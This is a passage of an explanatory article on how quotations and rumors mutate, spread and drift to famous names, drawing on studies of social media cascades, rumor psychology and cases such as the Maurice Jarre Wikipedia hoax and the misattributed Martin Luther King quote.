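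This difference alone could produce the disagreement. Suppose 5 percent of the people who copy a quotation change one word, and they are equally likely to make any of 20 changes. The first copier has a 5 percent chance of creating a new version. By the thousandth copy, 5 percent of copiers still change a word, but people have already made most of the 20 changes, so the chance of a new version is only about 0.4 percent.

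The MemeTracker files that Omodei and colleagues used also left out any quotation with fewer than five mentions. A variant that appeared late had little time to reach five, so the files probably omit a larger share of the changes people made after a quotation had become popular. The low rates on the curve are therefore not directly comparable to Facebook's 0.11.

The Facebook evidence also has a gap. Adamic and colleagues argue that a variant's popularity did not affect how often it was altered, citing a correlation above 0.95 between its popularity and its number of altered copies. But the number of altered copies can rise with popularity even while the rate of alteration falls. For example, a variant with 100 times as many copies might have only 30 times as many alterations. The steady rate over time and the good fit of the Yule process, which assumes a constant rate, are stronger evidence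 for their claim. Their result is the more credible one for pasted text, but it might not hold for quotations that people type from memory, where having read the line ten times could well help.

One version of a quotation can dominate even if people copy popular versions no more carefully than rare ones. In the Yule process, a common version stays common because people keep copying it. Omodei and colleagues likewise found that among versions differing by a word or so, one usually dominated.

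It is less clear whether changes help a message survive. Adamic and colleagues found almost no relation between mutation rate and the total number of copies. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) argues that new variants may keep a conspiracy claim alive by making it seem fresh to people who have tired of the old wording. Variants can also reach new audiences. On Facebook, liberals spread the original health care message, while conservatives spread versions blaming government or "Obamacare". A conspiracy claim can survive a complete rewording, but a quotation has less room to change because heavy rewording turns it into a different quotation.

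### When the original is itself invented

In the urn model, a writer can correct copying errors by returning to the source, such as Obama's speech. If someone invented the quotation, however, the earliest item in the urn is its first publication. A writer who traces the quotation back to that publication will restore any missing words and fix any misspellings, but the quotation will still be false.

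A simplified version of the model makes the difference concrete. Let *c* be the share of writers who copy from the first publication, and *m* the chance that a writer changes the wording. A new copy matches the first publication if its writer changed nothing and worked either from that publication or from a copy that still matched it. The share of matching copies, *q*, therefore settles where

$$q = (1-m)\,[\,c + (1-c)\,q\,]$$

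If each copy has a 0.11 chance of being changed, as with the Facebook message, and one writer in five goes back to the earliest version, the share of copies that match it, *q*, settles at about 62 percent. If half go back, it settles at about 80 percent. Going back makes copies of a genuine quotation more accurate, but it only makes the false wording of an invented one more uniform. Scholars have the same problem when they trace a faulty reference only as far as the paper that introduced it.

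A hoax from before the era of chatbots shows how this works. After the French film composer Maurice Jarre died in March 2009, Shane Fitzgerald, a student in Dublin, added an invented quotation to Jarre's Wikipedia page. It began "One could say my life itself has been one long soundtrack" and ended with Jarre imagining a final waltz playing in his head. According to *Student's Wikipedia hoax quote used worldwide in newspaper obituaries* in The Irish Times, the quotation appeared in the Guardian, the Independent, and Indian and Australian papers, and on BBC Music Magazine's website.

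The Guardian's correction, reprinted in CJR's *The Wikiback Effect* (2009), shows that its obituary opened with one part of the quotation and closed with another. The newspaper kept 41 of Fitzgerald's 52 words, in the same order, and added only an "and". It dropped the opening "One could say", so the line became a flat statement, "My life has been one long soundtrack". The changes were mostly cuts, with very little rewording, as the data from blogs and news sites would suggest.

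Wikipedia's editors did better than the journalists, deleting the unreferenced quotation twice on 30 March. Fitzgerald's third attempt stayed up for about 25 hours. But removing a quotation from its original source does not remove the copies. By Fitzgerald's account, no newspaper had noticed the hoax when he wrote to them weeks later, and the quotation was still on dozens of blogs and websites after the Guardian printed its correction.

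The Jarre case is weaker evidence than the list of outlets suggests, because fewer of them may have independently chosen to print the quotation. *A Jarre-ing Experience*, a blog post on The Wikipedian, could confirm the quotation in only one large English-language paper, the Guardian, along with India's Economic Times, and suggested that syndication had carried it further. When one paper automatically republishes another's article, the wording will match regardless of how accurately people copy quotations.

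Readers rarely go back to a source. In *Lost in Propagation*, Tan, Friggeri and Adamic (2016) followed 85 speeches and press releases through news articles and Facebook posts. The presidential speeches among them each led to about 47,000 shares of news articles on average, but people almost never shared the speeches themselves. The average article contained only about 20 percent of the words in its source, although the articles together covered nearly all of it. Someone who checked a quotation against a single article would usually see only a small extract that somebody else had chosen.

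### Prediction 2

**Once someone has published an invented quotation, people copy it in nearly the same wording, cut it to a short extract, and seldom check it against a recording or transcript.**

Cutting is the best supported of the three parts. Quotations got shorter as they spread, and people copied the shorter versions within a cluster more often. But little can be cut from an invented quotation that is already a single short sentence, so the prediction matters mostly for longer ones.

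There is good evidence that quotations keep their wording when people paste them, but less evidence that they do when people type them. A medium-length quotation would probably change more if reporters read it out on television or someone translated it. A practical test is to count the words in later copies that do not appear in the first published version. Omissions do not count against the prediction, but new words do. The Guardian's version of the Jarre quotation had one new word in 42. This part of the prediction would be wrong if later copies of a typical invented quotation commonly replaced a tenth or more of the words.

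Researchers have not directly measured how often people check a quotation. Links to a speech are a poor measure, since a reader can watch the speech without sharing it. The Obama line is better evidence, because most mentions did not match a recording that was available to everyone, though a writer who had listened might have let such a small difference pass. People might check more carefully when a quotation seems out of character or does real damage to a living politician. The prediction would be wrong if people other than the speaker and the inventor regularly checked the record and exposed invented quotations within the first few days. A reader did eventually expose the Poilievre quotation in the Times this way.

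## Which features make a claim more likely to be repeated

People repeat some invented quotations for years and forget others within a day. Psychologists have been trying since the 1940s to predict which unverified claims will spread. Allport and Postman proposed a formula that decade, which they called "the basic law of rumor".

### The basic law and its revisions

$$R \sim i \times a$$

*R* is the amount of rumor in circulation, *i* is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and *a* is the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the law multiplies importance by ambiguity, there is no rumor if nobody cares about the subject or if everyone has seen conclusive evidence.

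Suppose nobody is sure when Mayor Pratt's damaged bridge will reopen, so the ambiguity is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The subject's importance is 8 to commuters and 2 to everyone else. Multiplying importance by ambiguity gives 48 units of rumor among commuters and 12 among everyone else. If an engineers' report halves the ambiguity, rumor falls by 24 units among commuters but only 6 among everyone else. If importance and ambiguity were added instead, the report would reduce rumor by 3 units in both groups.

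Allport and Postman had little evidence for multiplying importance by ambiguity. According to Rosnow and Foster's *The Unravelling of Rumour and Gossip*, they adapted the law from Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on how people make predictions, not from research on rumors. Importance also proved hard to measure. In *Anxiety and Rumor*, Anthony (1973) tried to separate anxiety from importance by planting rumors that should have mattered equally to each of her four groups. She checked this by asking the members at the end, when the rumor itself might have changed their answers. The multiplication is also difficult to refute. The logarithm of *i* × *a* is log *i* + log *a*, so a researcher can turn the product into a sum by renumbering the points on the scales.

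Researchers still use the law. *Rumors Have Rules*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out a framework for judging rumors that takes uncertainty and significance from the law and adds factors such as novelty, emotion and trust in official information.

The psychologist Ralph Rosnow revised the law because it left out emotion. In his version, people spread rumors to cope with anxiety as well as uncertainty, since a story that explains a frightening situation makes it easier to bear. He added that people tend to pass on rumors they find credible, but that very anxious people pay less attention to plausibility. The threat behind a rumor can be physical, but DiFonzo and Bordia also include threats to a person's identity or to anything they cherish, so a politician's supposed insult to a group of voters could qualify.

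Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, objected that theories like Rosnow's assume the emotion comes before the rumor, as when a war or disaster makes people anxious and the anxiety feeds rumors. They argued that a story can also create an emotion in people who were calm, and that people pass it on partly for that reason. They call this emotional selection. The most popular legend in one of their experiments was that some people lick a certain toad to get high. The subject is unimportant to nearly everyone and few people are anxious about it, so neither the basic law nor Rosnow's revision explains why the story was so popular.

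### Noticing, believing and passing on

The basic law has one quantity, *R*, for a process with several steps. Someone has to notice a claim before they can repeat it, and they may repeat it whether or not they believe it. If *n* is the share of an audience who notice a claim, *b* the share of those who believe it, and *s* the chance that a believer or a non-believer repeats it, then

$$\text{share of the audience who repeat the claim} = n\,[\,b\,s_{\text{believer}} + (1-b)\,s_{\text{non-believer}}\,]$$

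Repost counts do not show how many people a false quotation has fooled. A lurid claim can be repeated more often than a bland one even if the same number of people believe both. Suppose 20 percent of an audience notice a bland claim, and 80 percent of those believe it while the rest do not. If 5 percent of the believers and 1 percent of the nonbelievers repeat it, 0.84 percent of the audience pass it on. Now suppose 40 percent notice a lurid claim and 40 percent of those believe it, but 10 percent of the believers and 5 percent of the nonbelievers repeat it. Then 2.8 percent of the audience pass it on, more than three times as many, although 16 percent of the audience believed the claim in each case.

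Transmission chains mostly measure memory, because participants have to retell whatever they were given. Acerbi (2022) explains in *From Storytelling to Facebook* that Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas improved on this by testing three phases separately: choosing to read a story, remembering and retelling it, and choosing to pass it on. These phases do not include belief. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* proposes that people believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits. If so, warnings should come to outnumber promises among popular beliefs, especially on subjects that people cannot easily check.

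### Disgust

Heath and colleagues used disgust to test emotional selection, though disgust seems an unlikely reason to share a story. They chose it partly because earlier research had listed its specific causes, such as contact with body fluids or eating something contaminated.

In Heath and colleagues' first study, 63 Duke University students rated 112 urban legends, most of them disgusting, and said how willing they would be to pass each one on. After controlling for other features, students were more willing to pass on legends that were interesting (a standardized effect of 0.49), plausible (0.34), disgusting (0.27) or surprising (0.24). Practical information and moral lessons made no clear difference. Disgust also made no clear difference when the analysis included only emotions, perhaps because the most disgusting stories were harder to believe.

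In the second study, an experiment, Heath and colleagues took 12 legends and wrote versions with different amounts of disgust. In one legend, a man finds a dead rat in his soda. He smells it before drinking in the mildest version, drinks the liquid in the middle version, and also swallows pieces of the rat in the worst. Each of 42 students read all 12 stories at one level of disgust. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to pass on the most disgusting versions was 0.71 points higher than for the mildest, while the middle versions gained only 0.07. Students also found the most disgusting versions the least plausible. They were more willing to repeat a story that they thought could be true, but disgust more than made up for the lost plausibility.

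The first two studies measured what people said they would do. In the third, Heath and colleagues counted how many of seven disgusting elements each of 76 disgusting legends contained, and how many of ten urban legend websites listed it. With each additional element, the chance that another site would list the legend rose by about 20 percent. This measure is closer to real behavior, but the people who run such sites may enjoy disgusting stories more than the public does.

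Acerbi did not find the same effect of disgust. He changed one detail in a short news story about a hospital disease outbreak, so that the infection came either from contaminated feces in the toilets or from people touching each other. In 120 chains of three people, the version with feces was not retold significantly better. In a separate experiment, people were less willing to share the feces version anonymously than the other version. The study was much larger than those of Heath and colleagues, but it used only one disgusting story, and the version without feces may have been unpleasant enough to hide an effect.

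Emotion in general may matter more than disgust. In *Chicken tumours and a fishy revenge*, 120 people read and recalled urban legends in chains of three. They recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than less emotional ones, and it made no difference whether the emotion was positive or negative. The study tested only memory, since participants did not choose what to pass on.

### Negative and threatening content

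Acerbi used the same method to test negative and threatening details, with a separate story for each. In the sharing experiment, 1,200 people in Britain said whether they would post the stories, half of them anonymously on a large site such as Reddit and half to friends. The figures below are the odds of sharing the version with the added detail divided by the odds of sharing the neutral version.

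| Detail | Retelling from memory | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Retold better | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Threatening | Retold better | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Disgusting | No significant difference | 0.7 | 0.9 (not significant) |

Negative content was remembered better and shared more, while threats were only remembered better. People were willing to share only 27 percent of the stories anonymously and 18 percent with friends. Acerbi suggests that preferences for certain kinds of content may be weaker online because sharing a post requires no memory. Results from transmission chains may therefore not fully apply to quotations that people can repost with one click.

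Participants only imagined sharing the stories, and no version had a positive detail, so it remains unclear whether people share bad news more than good news or only more than neutral news. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, negative emotional information was among the kinds of content most successfully passed on in retelling, while positive emotional information had no such advantage. But *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a study in which Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman followed New York Times articles for three months and found that the most shared ones were mostly positive. Their study is the best evidence against a general preference for bad news because they recorded what readers actually shared. Times readers sending articles to people they know may still behave differently from strangers arguing on social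 media.

### People's conduct and conflicts

A quotation is partly a claim about how somebody behaved, and some researchers hold that people are especially good at remembering social information. *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2015) compared urban legends about relationships between people with legends about dangers to survival. People retold the social legends better. But in a further study with 30 participants, neither type had a significant advantage when people chose what to read or pass on. That sample is too small to rule out a modest preference, but the result suggests that social information's advantage comes mostly from memory, which matters less when a quotation is in writing.

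Gossip about third parties may be no more likely to be repeated than other social information. In *Prestige and content biases*, people passed on information about who had done what with whom no better than descriptions of ordinary social interactions. The researchers defined gossip by the presence of a third party, not by how emotional the events were, so the result does not apply to bitter quarrels.

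The evidence that people favor hostile claims comes mainly from collections of real rumors. The psychologist Robert Knapp sorted rumors from the Second World War and found that the largest category was "wedge-drivers", which stirred up anger against groups such as Catholics, Jews or the British. During the 1943 race riots in Detroit, a rumor spread among white people that Black people had thrown a white baby from a bridge, while Black people heard that white sailors had thrown a Black baby. Heath and colleagues also cite an account of how the rumor grew among white residents. In the first version, a woman had been raped on the bridge. Later versions added that she had been killed, and then that her attacker had thrown her baby into the river.

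These examples fit emotional selection well, since each change made the story more infuriating. But collectors look for rumors in wars and riots, where hostility is common, so the examples cannot show how well hostile claims spread in ordinary times.

### Distinctive words in general sentences

Wording could help a quotation spread regardless of its subject. Testing this is difficult because famous lines usually come from famous people on dramatic occasions. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem in *You had me at hello* by using film scripts. They took about 2,200 lines that users of the film website IMDb had listed as memorable and paired each with a line of the same length that the same character spoke nearby. For example, they paired "Half a million dollars will always be missed" from *Jackie Brown* with the unlisted line "I know the type, trust me on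 this."

People could often tell which film line was the memorable one. In a pilot study, six people judged lines from films they had not seen and were right 78 percent of the time on average. About 11,300 people later took an online version of the test and averaged 72 percent. A line's wording therefore gives some indication of whether it will catch on.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues then compared each line with a large collection of news writing to measure how unusual it was. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the memorable line had the less common words. The memorable line's grammar was usually at least as ordinary as the other line's. Memorable lines were also more general, which made them easier to reuse. Among pairs that differed on a given measure, the memorable line had fewer third-person pronouns, such as "he" or "them", in 64 percent, less past tense in 58 percent, and more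 indefinite articles ("a" or "an") in 57 percent.

These differences are modest. A program that combined measures of distinctiveness, generality and similarity to advertising slogans picked the memorable line from a pair 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The study measured what people remember or like to quote, which only partly explains why a claim spreads. But when Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues kept only pairs in which the memorable line also appeared much more often on the web, the main results were the same.

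Fitzgerald's invented quotation for Maurice Jarre fits the pattern. "My life has been one long soundtrack" is a simple sentence with an unusual word in it, and an obituary of any film composer could have used it. The sentence that the New York Times wrongly attributed to Poilievre does not fit, because its phrase "resign their seats tonight" makes sense only to readers who know whose seats he supposedly meant. It was news because it was an attack on defectors, and its wording mattered little.

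A person who invents a quotation can choose any wording, while a reporter is limited to what the speaker said. If people prefer to repeat distinctive, general sentences, invented quotations should be repeated more often than real ones. Attaching a trusted speaker's name may also make a quotation more likely to be repeated.

### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known evidence that false claims have an advantage in spreading comes from Vosoughi and colleagues, who studied claims that about 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times between 2006 and 2017. They found the retweet cascades by searching for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking organizations, and used those organizations' verdicts to sort the claims into true, false and mixed.

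Vosoughi and colleagues found that false claims spread much further than true ones. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False political news spread further than false news on any other subject. The people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers and were less active on average, so their reach does not explain the difference. After they controlled for such characteristics, the odds of a retweet were 70 percent higher for falsehoods than for true claims.

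Fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate, and their choices could have distorted these results. To test this, three students checked a second set of claims that no fact-checking organization had covered. They agreed on the verdict for 90 percent of 13,240 cascades, and false claims again spread further. Removing accounts that a program identified as bots did not change the main conclusions.

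The results describe single cascades, but one claim can have many. More of the true rumors than of the false ones had over 1,000 cascades, meaning that more than 1,000 people posted them independently. The study therefore does not show that the average false claim reached more people in total than the average true one.

#### Why false claims might spread further

Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that false claims spread because they are new to people. They compared the topics of rumors that about 5,000 users had retweeted with a sample of the tweets each user had seen in the 60 days before retweeting. False rumors differed more from what users had already seen than true ones did. An invented quotation could easily share this advantage, because politicians repeat their talking points, but an inventor can have them say something they have never said.

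Replies to false rumors also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy, anticipation and trust. This seems to support Heath and colleagues, but counting emotional words does not show what disgusted the writers. Some may have been disgusted that anyone would post such a lie. Vosoughi and colleagues did not claim to have shown that novelty or emotion causes retweets.

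A retweet does not show that the person believed the claim. As Science News pointed out, the researchers did not inspect the full content of all the posts. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that most people share news for the same social reasons that they gossip, and are not mainly concerned with whether it is true. This is plausible, but retweet data cannot test it, because the same number of retweets could come from mostly believers or mostly amused skeptics.

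#### Comparing cascades of the same size

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false cascades were deeper and broader than true ones. Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of retweets, and breadth is the largest number of people at any one step. This made it look as if falsehoods spread differently, passing from person to person instead of from a few popular accounts.

Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalyzed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones whatever their subject, so Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades that had reached equal numbers of people. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. The differences remained when they applied the same method to videos, images, news and petitions, so the method can detect a difference where one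 exists.

Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explains the result with a standard model of disease. Each infected person can either infect someone else or stop being infectious. Let *R*₀ be the average number of people that each person infects. In a very large population, the next event is an infection with probability

$$p = \frac{R_0}{1+R_0}$$

A cascade of *s* people always contains *s* − 1 infections and *s* recoveries. The probability of any particular cascade *C* of that size is therefore

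$$\Pr(C) = g(C)\,p^{\,s-1}(1-p)^{s}$$

The factor *g*(*C*) depends on the order of the events and on who infected whom, but not on *R*₀. Among cascades of the same size, the terms containing *p* are identical and cancel out:

$$\Pr(C \mid s) = \frac{g(C)}{\sum_{C' \text{ of size } s} g(C')}$$

If two claims differ only in how likely people are to pass them on, their cascades will have the same range of shapes at any given size. The claim people are more likely to pass on will just produce more large cascades.

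Small differences in infectiousness can produce large differences in cascade size. In this kind of model, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − *R*₀) people if *R*₀ is below 1, where *R*₀ is the average number of further shares each sharer leads to. A true claim with an *R*₀ of 0.5 would have an average cascade of 2 people, while a false claim with an *R*₀ of 0.85, which is 70 percent higher, would average 6.7.

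The reanalysis supports the main finding that false cascades are larger and that a false claim is more likely than a true one to reach any given number of people, but not the idea that falsehoods have their own pattern of spreading. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander says policy should therefore focus on making people less likely to pass on false claims. The result also means that a quotation's features affect how far it spreads mainly by changing the chance that each reader repeats it.

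Even a more infectious claim usually fails to spread widely. According to the 2026 paper *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*, most cascades die out early, a few grow explosively, and a handful of key accounts often drive the largest ones. The average size of a small sample of cascades may therefore depend on a single very large one. Comparing how often two kinds of quotation pass some threshold, such as 1,000 reposts, is safer than comparing their average reach.

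### Prediction 3

**Quotations that are hostile, threatening or about conflict between people travel further than bland ones.**

The evidence is better for negative content in general than for any of these three kinds. Negative content did better in Acerbi's experiments on both retelling and sharing, although he used only one story. Threats helped retelling but did not clearly help sharing, so a threatening quotation should gain more when people repeat it in conversation than when they repost it. The evidence for hostility and conflict comes from wartime rumors and memory experiments, but no experiment described here asked people to choose between a hostile quotation and a bland one by the same speaker.

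Hostility probably does not help a quotation spread in every setting. The Jarre quotation was gentle, and newspapers around the world printed it because they needed a good line for an obituary. Reporters and authors choose quotations to suit the piece they are writing, so hostility should matter most in political news and where ordinary readers decide what to repeat.

Collections of exposed fabrications are, by themselves, a poor test of whether people repeat hostile quotations more than bland ones. A politician is more likely to object to an invented insult than to an invented compliment, and fact-checkers are more likely to investigate it, so hostile quotations would dominate these collections even if people repeated both kinds equally often. A fair test would follow the film study and pair hostile and bland quotations of similar length from the same speaker that the same account posted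 at around the same time. The prediction would be wrong if the hostile quotations were no more likely than the bland ones to pass a threshold of reposts.

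## How statements become attached to well-known names

People may repeat a line because of the name attached to it, and that name is often wrong. Sometimes this happens through drift, when people repeating an existing line replace whoever said it first with someone better known. In other cases, someone credits the words to a trusted name from the start so that others will believe them. Drift usually leaves an older version, under another name or none, that a checker can find by searching old books and newspapers. When someone has invented both the words and the credit, there is no older version to find, and a checker can only report that the words do not appear in the speaker's record.

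### Forgetting who said it

Statements drift to other names more easily when people forget the original speaker, a failure of source memory. Mirny and Spiller (2025), in *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts*, measured such failures in 13 experiments with 7,510 participants. In the first, 399 people saw the names and photographs of eight strangers, each with two factual statements, such as "Aristotle was a Greek philosopher", and two opinions, such as that chocolate ice cream tastes better than zucchini. Participants then tried to pick the person behind each statement from 16 faces, half of them new. They correctly matched 46.8 percent of the opinions and 34.3 percent of the facts. Guessing among the eight familiar faces would have given 12.5 percent.

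The gap was smaller in later experiments with apartment reviews, book reviews and medical advice, usually three to five percentage points. Mirny and Spiller attribute the gap to what an opinion reveals about the speaker, which links the words to the person in memory. Results for facts about the speakers themselves, such as "I play tennis every Monday", supported this explanation. People matched 42.2 percent of these facts to the right face, about the same as for opinions (41.1 percent) and more than for facts about the world (38.2 percent).

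In another experiment, some participants were told that the people pictured were only passing on book reviews written by others. They matched 27.5 percent of the opinions and 26.5 percent of the facts to the right person, compared with 36.8 and 33.5 percent among participants who thought the people pictured were the authors. Participants were thus worse at remembering who had passed on a statement than who had written it. Opinions also seemed to lose their advantage over facts when the people pictured were retellers, but the evidence for this change is weak (p = 0.09). Three further experiments, one of them with media sources, found no advantage for opinions.

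Most quotations that people care about are opinions, which should make their speakers easier to remember. But a general saying about courage or lies contains few clues about who said it. Memorable film lines tend to be general, which makes them easy to reuse but probably also makes people more likely to forget who said them. This is only an inference from Mirny and Spiller's results, since they did not test sayings.

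Mistakes about who said something lean toward people with authority, whereas forgetting alone would produce random errors. When Mirny and Spiller labeled some speakers as doctors, participants misattributed laypeople's facts to doctors more often than laypeople's opinions. They showed no matching tendency to credit doctors' facts to laypeople. In 2004, Alison Fragale and Chip Heath reported a related pattern, in which people credited statements they believed to the more credible source.

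That can be a sensible guess. Suppose a reader remembers a claim but not whether it came from a newspaper or a gossip site, and has read equally many claims from each. If 90 percent of the newspaper's claims are true and 50 percent of the gossip site's are, then for a claim that the reader is sure is true,

$$\Pr(\text{newspaper} \mid \text{true}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 0.64$$

When a reader tells someone else that a claim was in the newspaper, the listener will take that as a reason to believe it. But the only evidence that the newspaper printed the claim was the reader's belief in it.

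### Drift toward famous names

In a 2009 Forbes article cited by A Way with Words' *Churchillian Drift*, the British quotation specialist Nigel Rees described how the person who first said something is "elbowed to one side and replaced by someone more famous". He called this process "Churchillian Drift".

Quote Investigator, a website that traces sayings to their origins, has investigated the remark that a lie travels around the globe while the truth is putting on its shoes. People have credited it to at least nine authors, from Jonathan Swift to Terry Pratchett. Someone attributed a version to Mark Twain in 1919, nine years after his death, but the site does not consider that good evidence that he said it.

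The wording of a quotation can change along with the name attached to it. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, people shared a line attributed to Twain, saying he had never killed a man but had read "many obituaries with great pleasure". Shapiro's *You can quote them* traces it to the lawyer Clarence Darrow's 1926 testimony to Congress. The transcript reads "I never killed anybody, but I often read an obituary notice with great satisfaction." Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, had printed a slightly different wording before he found the transcript.

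Sometimes the target of a joke changes too. Winston Churchill supposedly said that an empty car drew up and Clement Attlee, his political rival, got out. Langworth, in *All the "Quotes" Churchill Never Said*, reports an 1879 version in which the thin actress Sarah Bernhardt arrives in an empty carriage. According to Air & Space's *The Illustrious History of Misquoting Winston Churchill*, Langworth estimates that Churchill may never have said at least 80 of the famous lines credited to him.

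Geary points out in *What is Churchillian Drift?* that sayings become attached to people already known for good lines, not just to anyone famous. Garson O'Toole, who runs Quote Investigator under that pen name, adds that a famous name improves the line. He told Michigan Public (2017) that if a speaker says a joke is Twain's, people are "prepared to laugh at it". A passage from his book, quoted on Goodreads' *Hemingway Didn't Say That Quotes* page, compares the famous person to a host who becomes more popular along with the stray line.

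O'Toole's point helps resolve a conflict with the rumor experiments of Altay, Claidière and Mercier, which imply that credible sources mostly disappear in retelling. A forecast from their rates, 0.635 for keeping a source and 0.031 for inventing one, ignores the possibility that people repeat a line more often when it has a good name on it. If they repeat named versions *w* times as often as nameless ones, the share *s* of copies that carry a name changes as follows:

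$$s_{n+1} = \frac{0.635\,w\,s_n + 0.031\,(1-s_n)}{1 + (w-1)\,s_n}$$

The share settles near 8 percent with *w* = 1, as before, about 33 percent with *w* = 2, and about 47 percent with *w* = 3. Twain's name can spread even if few people add it, provided others prefer to pass on the copies that have it. The rates come from experiments on rumors about friends of friends, though, and people may be much less likely to drop Twain's name than a friend's.

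Collections of misattributed sayings do not show how often sayings drift to well-known names. Zwicky (2017), in *No, they didn't say that*, quotes a review noting that many of the lines O'Toole investigated were genuine, including Andy Warhol's about being famous for 15 minutes. O'Toole filled his book mainly with fakes, probably because they make better stories.

### Martin Luther King and Jessica Dovey

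Quotations usually take years to drift to a famous name, but in 2011 one did so in about a day. After bin Laden's death, Jessica Dovey, a 24-year-old American teaching English in Kobe, Japan, wrote on Facebook that she would "mourn the loss of thousands of precious lives" but would "not rejoice in the death of one, not even an enemy." She then added a passage from Martin Luther King's 1963 book *Strength to Love*, in quotation marks and with his name at the end. It began "Returning hate for hate multiplies hate" and included "Darkness cannot drive out darkness; only light can do that."

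One of Dovey's friends apparently shared the post, and the quotation marks that separated her sentence from King's disappeared in copying, so all four sentences appeared to be King's. Dovey told CNN that an iPhone copy-and-paste had gone wrong. Shapiro notes that the biggest boost seems to have come from the entertainer Penn Jillette, who posted the quotation to 1.6 million Twitter followers on Monday 2 May.

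Dovey's sentence also circulated on Twitter without the rest, which left King credited only with words he had never said. "I will mourn" had been shortened to "I mourn". By the definitions used here, this is a misattribution rather than a fabrication, because Dovey wrote the sentence.

In *Anatomy of a Fake MLK Quotation*, McArdle writes that she saw the sentence on Twitter and was about to repost it, but hesitated because it "didn't sound right". She searched, concluded that it was probably fake and said so on her blog that night. By the next morning, bloggers had traced it to Dovey. McArdle added that she might not have noticed anything wrong if she had seen it on Facebook, where King's real words followed the sentence.

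Other people were less careful. *MLK/Bin Laden Quote*, a blog post, warns readers about false attributions to Twain and Churchill, but its writer had "liked" the quotation when a friend posted it. Jillette said that he had checked it before posting, but "not enough", according to iMediaEthics' *Watch out for fake quotes*. The people exposing the error wrongly assumed that it was deliberate. A Salon writer accused Jillette of making the quotation up, and McArdle at first assumed that whoever started it had done so on purpose, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Osama bin Laden's death sparked a fake Martin Luther King quote*.

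### Words written for a name

Shane Fitzgerald, the Dublin student who invented the Maurice Jarre quotation, chose the name first and then wrote words to suit it. Jarre died on 28 March 2009. In *Lazy journalism exposed by online hoax*, Fitzgerald says he had been waiting several days for a suitable news story when television reported the death early on 30 March. He went straight to Jarre's Wikipedia page and added a quotation that mentioned a soundtrack and a waltz. In it, Jarre says "Music was my life, music brought me to life" and predicts that people will remember him for his music. The Guardian's obituary appeared on 31 March.

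Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the hoax took less than 15 minutes and that Fitzgerald designed the quotation to appeal to obituary writers. He thought newspapers might avoid it because it had no source and might seem "too good to be true". He kept it general so that it would not harm Jarre's reputation, which also made it harder to catch, since it contained no date, event or opinion that could conflict with anything Jarre had said.

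Wikipedia's editors removed one of Fitzgerald's attempts after only six minutes, as CJR recounts. They had noticed that the quotation had no reference, which requires no knowledge of Jarre. The journalists seem to have relied on whether the quotation sounded right, and Fitzgerald had written it to sound right.

Something similar happened after the British actor Patricia Routledge died in 2025. Eden (2025), in *You did no fact checking, and I must scream*, describes how the Independent and the Express ran a reflective essay in her voice that had been going around social media. The essay says she would turn 95 "this coming Monday", but her 95th birthday fell on a Saturday. It also says she took her best-known television role, Hyacinth Bucket, at 50, but she was about 60. Eden found these errors in ten minutes and had debunked the essay a month before the newspapers used it. The Independent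 removed it after he wrote to them, but the Express did not. The earliest copies he found dated from 24 July 2025, and he could not find out who wrote it.

Unlike the Jarre quotation, the essay contained many details that a reporter could have checked. Its gentle, modest and slightly wistful tone, which readers might expect from an elderly actor, was apparently enough to make the attribution believable.

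### Borrowing a trusted name

Fitzgerald wanted to embarrass journalists, but other people use a well-known name to make a false claim believable. After a mass stabbing in Southport, England, in 2024, Elon Musk shared a far-right politician's post containing a fake Daily Telegraph headline credited to one of the newspaper's reporters. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, call this practice deceptive source misattribution.

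The person who first uses the name need not intend to deceive. Vaccari and colleagues also describe a realistic video of a nuclear war breaking out, which spread on WhatsApp in 2018 with the BBC's logo on it. A company had made it to test how its clients would react to a disaster and had labeled it as fiction, but the copies that spread lacked the label, and the BBC had to issue a clarification.

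Vaccari and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,580 British WhatsApp users in May and June 2023 to measure the effect of attaching a trusted name to a message. Each person saw one mocked-up message, either true or false, about climate change or voter identification. It either had no source or carried the BBC News logo, the BBC's web address and a link. In one false message, the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the figure in the true version was 0.1 to 0.2°C.

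Participants rated the message's accuracy from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), and used a similar scale to say how likely they were to respond in various ways. These are the averages:

| Message | Believed it | Would share it | Would ask the sender for more information | Would check it online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, BBC label | 2.01 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 2.26 |
| False, BBC label | 1.89 | 0.87 | 1.61 | 2.23 |
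| True, no source | 1.84 | 0.81 | 1.79 | 2.35 |
| False, no source | 1.65 | 0.73 | 1.78 | 2.27 |

When neither message had a source, people found the true one slightly more believable than the false one. Adding the BBC label to the false message made it about as believable as the true message without the label.

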